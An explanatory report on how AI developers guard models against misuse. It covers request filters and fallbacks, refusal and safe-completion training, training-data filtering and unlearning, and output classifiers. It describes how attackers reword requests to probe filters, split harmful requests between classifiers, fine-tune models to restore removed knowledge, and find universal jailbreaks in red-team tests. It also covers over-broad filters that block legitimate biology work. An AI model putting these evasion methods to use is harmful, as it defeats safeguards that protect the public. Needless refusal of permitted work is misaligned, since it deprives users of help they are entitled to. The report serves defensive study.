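Some outside evidence suggests that Fable 5's safeguards as a whole are hard to beat. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models using 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed with expert guidance. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok 4.5, the random search found 63 and the expert-guided search found 385. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. However, the test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so it has much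 the same gap as the 2025 study. It also can't show how much of Fable 5's success was due to filtering requests rather than training the model or checking its answers. Timm and colleagues recommend using independent filters on inputs and outputs, so that one can catch what the other misses.

### What should happen after a flag

Once a filter flags a request, the operator has to decide what to do with it. The main options differ in how much they hinder an innocent user and how much they reveal to an attacker.

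| Response | What an innocent user loses | What an attacker learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The whole answer | That the filter fired |
| Fallback with a notice | The advantage of the stronger model | That the filter fired |
| Pause | Time, and perhaps the stronger model's answer | That the filter fired |
| Silently weaker help | Some quality, without knowing it | Possibly nothing |

Anthropic uses fallback for most flagged requests in its apps because it considers an answer from a weaker model much better than a refusal. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

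A fallback limits an attacker to what the weaker model can do, so the fallback's safety depends on that model. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because its classifiers fire so consistently. The company therefore concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift on such tasks beyond Opus 4.8. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether to release Fable 5, but attackers can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 gives them. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which may also block the request.

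The weaker fallback model may also be easier to attack. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

All the visible responses let attackers test the filter by rewording a request until it gets through. Anthropic tries to make this more expensive by charging for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears. The charge applies to requests involving biology, the development of advanced AI models, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories, so fewer people should be charged for requests blocked by mistake. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output.

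### The safety margin

Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that it considered very likely to be harmless. It calls this band a safety margin. The margin lies between clearly harmless requests and those that are clearly harmful or have both legitimate and harmful uses. With a wide margin, an attacker has to make a dangerous request look very ordinary to get it through.

At launch in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, counting both correct and mistaken flags. The rate varied widely between users. A biologist would have seen fallbacks constantly, because the filter initially caught almost all biology questions, while a novelist might never see one. Anthropic says it accepted this because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. For people who didn't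 need help with biology, the broad filter was clearly better than a delay. Even biologists lost little, since a delay would have left them with only the weaker models.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology margin. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on data produced with the new rules. In Anthropic's tests this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. The change mostly benefited students, medical staff and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback.

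Raising the threshold on the same classifier could produce a reduction like this, but it would let through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. A better classifier can let through more harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic describes the update mainly as a better classifier, and says it checked that the new version still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research. But the 85 per cent figure measures only fallbacks, so it can't show whether the classifier now misses more harmful requests.

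By contrast, Anthropic widened the margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, as mentioned above, yet reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This is possible if the classifier got better at recognising requests it was never meant to block. False positives still lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The model has the same parameters as Mythos 5.1, but paddo notes that it scored 5.1 points lower because cybersecurity safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

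Fable 5.2, the newest version, keeps the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the model's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still warns on its help page that Fable users should expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity work. The launch figure of under 5 per cent may not hold for Fable 5.2, because both the model and the filters have changed since June.

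### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users were not supposed to notice. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other companies' development of powerful AI without adequate safeguards, so it limited the model's help with tasks such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. According to the original wording of the system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would answer flagged requests itself, but less effectively, rather than pass them to another model.

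The system card listed several ways to do this. One was to change the prompt before the model processed it. Another was to use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's internal states to push its behaviour in a particular direction. A third was a small amount of additional training that adjusts only a few of the model's parameters. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

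Many AI researchers objected. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, opposed the restriction itself, arguing that a company worried about runaway AI progress should stop using its own best model for AI development and let everyone else have it (Fortune, 2026). *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, described the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's principles, and the hidden limits as the damaging part.

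Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch and apologised. Flagged requests about AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. According to the company's explanation, which appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), a visible safeguard takes time to build because attackers can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which had allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives. In a further passage, reproduced by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that visible limits would cause more false positives while it improved its classifiers.

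Hidden limits make it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts, because they can't tell when the filter has fired. But innocent users can't tell either. A researcher might spend days on a poor design without realising that the system had weakened the advice. Someone comparing Fable 5 with a rival model might publish the wrong conclusion.

Hidden limits also make the filter harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards, but users can't report a block they don't know about. The estimate of very few false positives would therefore have rested on Anthropic's own checks, and outsiders would have had little chance of finding the mistakes.

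The restriction on AI development still applies to Fable 5.2 and remains visible. It covers a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training systems and chip design, and flagged requests now fall back to Opus 5. Willison welcomed the change to visible limits but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this restriction altogether.

### Ten harmful requests in ten million

In the earlier example of one million requests, the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, and nearly all its flags were mistakes. A classifier that flags far less often can have the same problem if misuse is rarer still. Suppose that a service handles 10 million exchanges and its classifier flags 0.05 per cent of them, a rate that Anthropic has reported for a newer version of its Constitutional Classifiers. Suppose also that 10 of the exchanges are seriously harmful, a number chosen to represent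 a rare but very serious kind of misuse.

10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 flags

10 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2 per cent correct, at most

The 0.2 per cent figure assumes that the classifier catches all 10 harmful exchanges. If it catches only five, 0.1 per cent of its flags are correct. This percentage also depends heavily on how common misuse is. With 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 10 and the same number of flags, up to 20 per cent of the flags could be correct.

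In the original example, the service wrongly flags at least 4,990 harmless exchanges to catch 10 harmful ones. If a flag leads to a fallback, at least 499 people get a somewhat worse answer for each dangerous request diverted. This seems reasonable if the dangerous request could have helped someone start an epidemic, but it would be much harder to justify if the request could at worst have led to a stolen password.

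If every flag led to a ban, 499 harmless users would lose their accounts for each dangerous user removed. Some would lose access to their work, and a false accusation of planning a biological attack could do them much more damage than an inferior answer from a fallback. A fallback also affects only one conversation and is easy to reverse, whereas a ban lasts until the user successfully appeals.

A flag can still be a useful reason to look more closely. Anthropic's self-assessment system, for example, asks Claude after each response whether the conversation seems harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, which would mean about 100,000 mistaken flags in 10 million conversations, far too many for automatic bans. But the system also gives each conversation a priority score, so human reviewers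 can start with the most worrying cases.

An operator who waits for several flags from the same account may still suspect an innocent user, because a filter can repeat the same mistake. If the mistakes were independent, two flags would be much stronger evidence than one. But a toxicologist may trigger the same filter thirty times a month for the same innocent reason, and will look more suspicious each time unless someone checks what the questions were about.

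## Output prevention through training: models that decline or lack the knowledge

Input filters leave the model unchanged. A developer can also build a safeguard into the model, either by training it to decline harmful requests, which suppresses the capability without removing it, or by trying to keep it from learning what an attacker would want to know.

### Refusal training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. Developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards, by training it on examples of such requests followed by refusals. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a second model called a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

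Siddiqui and colleagues point out that developers must first identify the behaviour they want to prevent, which isn't always easy. The model then has to generalise from the examples, and it may start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The reward model may also score responses wrongly on subjects its training didn't cover, and the main model can learn to exploit those mistakes.

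A model trained in this way judges the request, much as an input filter does, so it has the same trouble with requests whose wording hides their purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so at least one of the responses must have been wrong.

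The problem is worst in dual-use fields such as biology, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. If the model can only comply or refuse, the people who write its rules must either block many legitimate questions or allow some dangerous answers.

### Safe-completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described safe-completions, an alternative to refusal training that it had used to train GPT-5. The model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. Both methods count as output prevention, but refusal training is based on whether the user's request (the input) is acceptable, while safe-completion training is based on whether the model's answer (the output) is.

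OpenAI first gives a model a request together with the relevant safety rules and records its reasoning and answer. A second model discards unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains a new model on the remaining examples without showing it the rules, so that it learns to recall and apply them unprompted. The new model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

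The second stage is reinforcement learning with two scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's legitimate aims in another way. The following invented numbers show how the formula treats different answers to a dual-use question.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
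| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a borderline passage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general explanation scores highest here, as OpenAI intends, but the borderline answer also scores much higher than the bare refusal. If the model can't find a good safe alternative, the formula may give a higher score to an answer that slightly breaks the rules than to one that is perfectly safe but useless.

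OpenAI also changed the test in its rules on crime from whether a user seemed to be seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a practical guide. The request still matters. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even a question it could otherwise answer. Both reward models also see the request alongside the answer.

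These judgements happen only during training. Once the model is in use, it has to produce safe answers by itself, and a mistake reaches the user unless the system also checks outputs.

### How the two methods compare

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking is also newer and more capable than o3, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of safe-completions.

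The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer every prompt four times. An AI grader sorted the prompts into harmless, dual-use and malicious, and judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's rules. It then rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious prompts, though it was slightly worse on malicious prompts about crime. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

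Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point in the controlled pair. Part of this increase comes from the scoring scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, general safety education scores 2 and a suitable alternative scores 3. A model that learns to add safety information or alternatives to its refusals will score higher even if few malicious users want them. The smaller gains on harmless and dual-use prompts are better evidence that people got more of the help they asked for.

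OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's rules or the names of the models.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
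| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completions also seem to make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts stayed the same while helpfulness rose by about half a point.

The controlled comparison is good evidence that safe-completions reduce the burden on legitimate users without making ordinary use less safe. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the prompts were a fixed sample and nobody reworded them in response to the models' answers.

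Later research has continued to look for something better than a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach than OpenAI. It doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. It contrasts this with SafeSteer, a 2025 method that pushes a model towards safe content by adjusting its internal states while it runs.

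### Unlearning

Training a model to give refusals or safe-completions does not remove what it learned in pretraining, so someone who can retrain the model may be able to recover that knowledge. Unlearning is meant to prevent this. Developers train the model to do badly on a "forget set" of material they want it to lose, while preserving its performance on a "retain set" of material they want it to keep.

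Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, adds small sets of trainable parameters at several points in the model. Training keeps the model's internal states the same on harmless text but pushes them as far as possible from their original pattern on dangerous text. This is meant to disrupt the processing the model would need to produce a harmful answer.

Such methods have not held up well under fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that earlier researchers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred training steps. They also found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts a protected model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove the protection by accident.

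### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* tests the alternative of removing dangerous material from the training data before pretraining. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

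Assessing hundreds of millions of documents with a language model would take a lot of computation, so the filter had two stages. It first searched each document for terms on a blocklist drawn from biology papers. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then assessed the rest and removed those it scored as dangerous. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

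The researchers compared two versions of this filter. The strong version removed every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This amounted to about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9 per cent of those in a shorter final phase of training. The weak version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only about 5 per cent of the documents there, which means the classifier cleared nearly half of those the blocklist had flagged.

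To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but relatively harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

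On the harder version of the multiple-choice test, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they scored about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. Circuit breaking gave similar results at this stage. It did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple choice and slightly worse on the harder version.

The methods differed much more when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

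### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply the text.

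*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes the same weakness in models with online search. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is so easy to find, an attacker could read it without the model, which limits the uplift. This is true of looking up a fact, but less convincing for a capable model that can explain a difficult paper, combine it with others and help when an experiment goes wrong.

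For a hosted model, this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without certain knowledge and then connect it to a restricted database for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Everyone else would use the same model without the database.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering training data has worked less well against toxic language and a general willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove such content were sometimes easier to attack. One possible reason is that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

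They suggest that the difference is between knowledge and tendencies. A specific scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, so removing them can keep the model from learning it. Tendencies such as rudeness or compliance can emerge from all kinds of text and need no special knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

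The researchers also taught the filtered models false biology, hoping to make the accurate knowledge even harder to restore. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models better at guessing answers about biology.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous passage wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens from the training data instead. Their models were too small to have seriously dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping related knowledge of biology.

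One way to filter medical tokens from training data is to leave them in the text but not train the model to predict them. Another is to also replace them with a blank marker, so that the model never sees them. In tests, for the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, an unfiltered model could match token filtering with the blank marker using less than 1/7,000 of the computation, and document filtering using about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

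The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, which suggests that a model doesn't need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn to decline questions about it.

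These results are encouraging, but today's leading models have far more than 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers already use some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues complain that the developers who mention filtering don't explain precisely what they removed or how they tested the result.

Developers of biological models have excluded specific kinds of data from training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans, other animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. The study measures how much computation it takes to restore abilities lost through filtering in protein models of different sizes,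 because results from language models may not apply to them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published an unusually clear before-and-after comparison for a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, the company had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data used in the middle phase of training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. The company removed it from both but kept general coding tasks.

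Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
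| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. The version with the material scored about 57 percentage points higher than K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain.

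The effect may have been so small for several reasons. The launch post on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Moonshot therefore didn't start again from filtered data, and the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Moonshot may also have missed some of the relevant material, or the general coding tasks may have taught the model most of what it needed, since someone who can understand and debug a large program already has many of the skills needed to attack it.

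The result is therefore poor evidence that a developer can remove hacking ability late in training, but it doesn't show that filtering from the start would fail. The test may also understate the effect, because a model that solves 90 per cent of the tasks can't score much higher. The gap between the two versions might be wider on harder problems. The comparison also doesn't measure how easily someone could restore the lost skill by fine-tuning the released model.

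Independent tests confirm that K3.1 Pro is still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners just months earlier, and now anyone can download a model that performs comparably on these tests.

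According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and argued that open models help more organisations secure their own software. This goal is more modest than making the model safe, and AISI's finding is compatible with it, because Mythos 5 dates from June and is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. But K3.1 Pro might have stayed behind the leading closed models even without the removal.

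Moonshot had reason not to depend on refusals. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that when the British and American government institutes tested the earlier K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks.

### What these safeguards cost

Refusal training leads models to refuse some harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Safe-completions reduce this problem, but a professional who needs exact figures still gets only a general answer.

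Filtering training data can deprive all users of useful knowledge, and standard tests may not reveal the loss. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent damage to abilities outside biology, and they also tested school and college biology. But they excluded virology from the tests of knowledge worth keeping because it overlapped too much with the dangerous material, so their tests can't show how much legitimate virology the filter removed, which is what a doctor or vaccine researcher would most want to know.

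Rathi and Radford's experiment suggests how large such a loss can be. When they put common health questions to models trained with token filtering, the answers were about a tenth as likely to be correct. They intended this result, since medicine stood in for a dangerous subject, but in a real product it would be a serious loss to patients.

Mistakes in a data filter are also slow to correct. When Anthropic decided that its biology classifier for Fable 5 was too broad, it could retrain the classifier without changing the model. As Siddiqui and colleagues point out, a developer who discovers after pretraining that the data filter missed dangerous documents may have to retrain the whole model. If the filter removed too much, the developer can add the missing material through further training or a search tool, but only after noticing that it is missing.

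Some researchers are looking for methods that tolerate more labelling mistakes. *DETER* (2026) reports that an alternative called SGTM can outperform filtering when labels are imperfect. DETER's own method keeps the dangerous documents in pretraining and tries to use them to make the model harder to fine-tune on their subject later.

### Is knowledge too interconnected to remove?

Filtering training data also faces the objection that a model's knowledge is too interconnected to remove selectively. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a filter must find almost everything that contributes to a capability, and that a model may work out harmful information from harmless sources. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2 as an early example, since it picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

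Their own experiment is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because their models lost most of their medical ability but kept their biology knowledge. The results for K3.1 Pro support a weaker version. Facts about a particular virus may appear in relatively few documents, but hacking draws on skills that programmers use every day, and a model without all of those skills would not be useful for coding.

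Siddiqui and colleagues reply that raising an attacker's costs is still worthwhile, and *Deep Ignorance* helps to estimate those costs. Each fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is cheap, and someone who can run 10,000 training steps can probably run a few thousand more. Good training material is harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find considerable expertise. Truly dangerous material might cost even more.

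A cost like that would stop most people acting alone, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford it. With an open-weight model, only one person has to pay it, because they can share the altered copy with everyone else.

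## Output prevention through checking: stopping an answer or action before it takes effect

An output check can stop a harmful answer that the model has already begun, whereas training only makes the model less likely to write one. The check is usually a separate classifier that scores the answer as the model writes it and blocks the rest if the score gets too high.

### Holding back the answer or streaming it

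Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. A provider that checks the complete answer first has to keep the user waiting until the model finishes. If it shows the answer at once and checks it afterwards, the user may read or copy harmful text before the system withdraws it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a compromise in which a classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop the model partway.

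An unfinished answer is harder to judge than a complete one. Li and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on complete texts tend to react late when used on fragments. They therefore trained a classifier on about 29,000 prompts and responses with labels for individual words. The classifier scores each new token and stops the answer after a preset number have been flagged as harmful. Raising this number reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through.

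In tests, the classifier was about as accurate as those that read complete answers, and it needed on average only the first 18 per cent of the tokens, or 180 tokens of a 1,000-token answer. That delay hardly matters if the answer describes a long laboratory process, but it could matter a lot if the only dangerous detail comes near the beginning. The labels were also crude, because the researchers marked nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful in each sentence that a language model judged harmful, and ignored the other words. Some newer methods, such as *NExT-Guard* (2026), try to avoid using word-by-word labels.

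A provider can also hold back each token long enough to check it. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested this on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8 per cent less text. Adding a processor dedicated to the checks cut that loss to 0.6 per cent. Few users would notice a tenth of a second, so speed is not a good reason to show text before checking it. But the system can't take back tokens that looked harmless when it released them and later turn out to be part of something dangerous.

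### What the answer reveals

An output check can examine the answer, which an input filter has to predict. In the earlier examples, the check could distinguish a harmless correction to a program from working malware, and let through an answer that only explains why poisoning a reservoir is difficult. Disguising a request is also less effective if the answer states the dangerous information plainly.

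However, an answer can be hard to interpret without the request. "Double the second ingredient and leave it overnight" might be advice about bread or about a poison. Attackers exploit this by getting a model to write answers that look innocent on their own. A separate input filter doesn't necessarily help, because the request may look innocent too.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published test results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, so readers can see how much each design change achieved. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original system, which was meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as it streamed.

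The name comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. For example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers to fit the rules. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and known types of jailbreak, then trained both classifiers on this material. If a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

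At each token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. A block was final, so one high score partway through a harmless answer would cut it off. To discourage such mistakes, the researchers increasingly trained the classifier on its highest score so far instead of its latest.

Sharma and colleagues then invited people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody found a jailbreak that made it answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. One participant seemed to have done so, but a software fault had delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai.

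A refined version was much more practical. It reduced the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The extra refusals amount to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase was not statistically significant.

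Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each classifier contributed, using a sample of prompts written by people who had attacked the prototype. About 14 per cent of these prompts worked against a model with safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction, but the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the prompts that still worked.

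In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week. For the first five days no participant got detailed answers to all eight questions, but by the end four of the 339 had, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argues that the test was easier than a real attack, because an automated grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week, but in normal use it could respond to attacks as it discovered them.

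### Judging the request and answer together

Anthropic's later tests showed that attackers could exploit the gap between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes some attacks that scattered a harmful request through harmless material and others that produced answers whose meaning depended on the request.

These attacks often made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under another. An attacker who got past the classifiers would therefore have got less reliable help. But because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find disguises that reduced the model's capability less.

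They solved this with an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the request that led to it. It first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the answer alongside the prompt as the answer grows. The researchers didn't need a new training method because their existing input classifier also worked well when they gave it both the prompt and the answer.

Paid attackers tested both the old pair of classifiers and the new exchange classifier. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four.

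This result points in the expected direction but is weaker evidence than it looks. If every query had the same chance of success and the two designs were equally easy to break, luck would produce a result at least this good for the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed adds some support. Four attacks on the old design answered all eight questions, and their discoverers reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier answered all eight, and it took 100 hours.

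The exchange classifier also made the safeguards about 50 per cent more expensive, because it used a larger model to check answers than the old system did.

### Making the check cheaper

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, the two-stage arrangement described earlier for input filters. Many false positives were acceptable from the small first-stage classifier because a flag led to a second check instead of a refusal.

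The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. The system was about as hard to break, with five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. The small classifier still accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining compute (0.33 of the 0.43), so the best way to save more was to find a first stage that needed less.

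The researchers turned to activation probes, which reuse numbers that the guarded model has already computed. An output check needs a new score at every token, so the formula given earlier for a prompt becomes:

z<sub>t</sub> = w · h<sub>t</sub> + b

p<sub>t</sub> = σ(average of the latest 16 values of z)

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token t, and p<sub>t</sub> is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The other symbols mean the same as before. Averaging prevents a single odd token from blocking an answer. In live use, the researchers replaced the 16-token average with a moving average that needs less memory.

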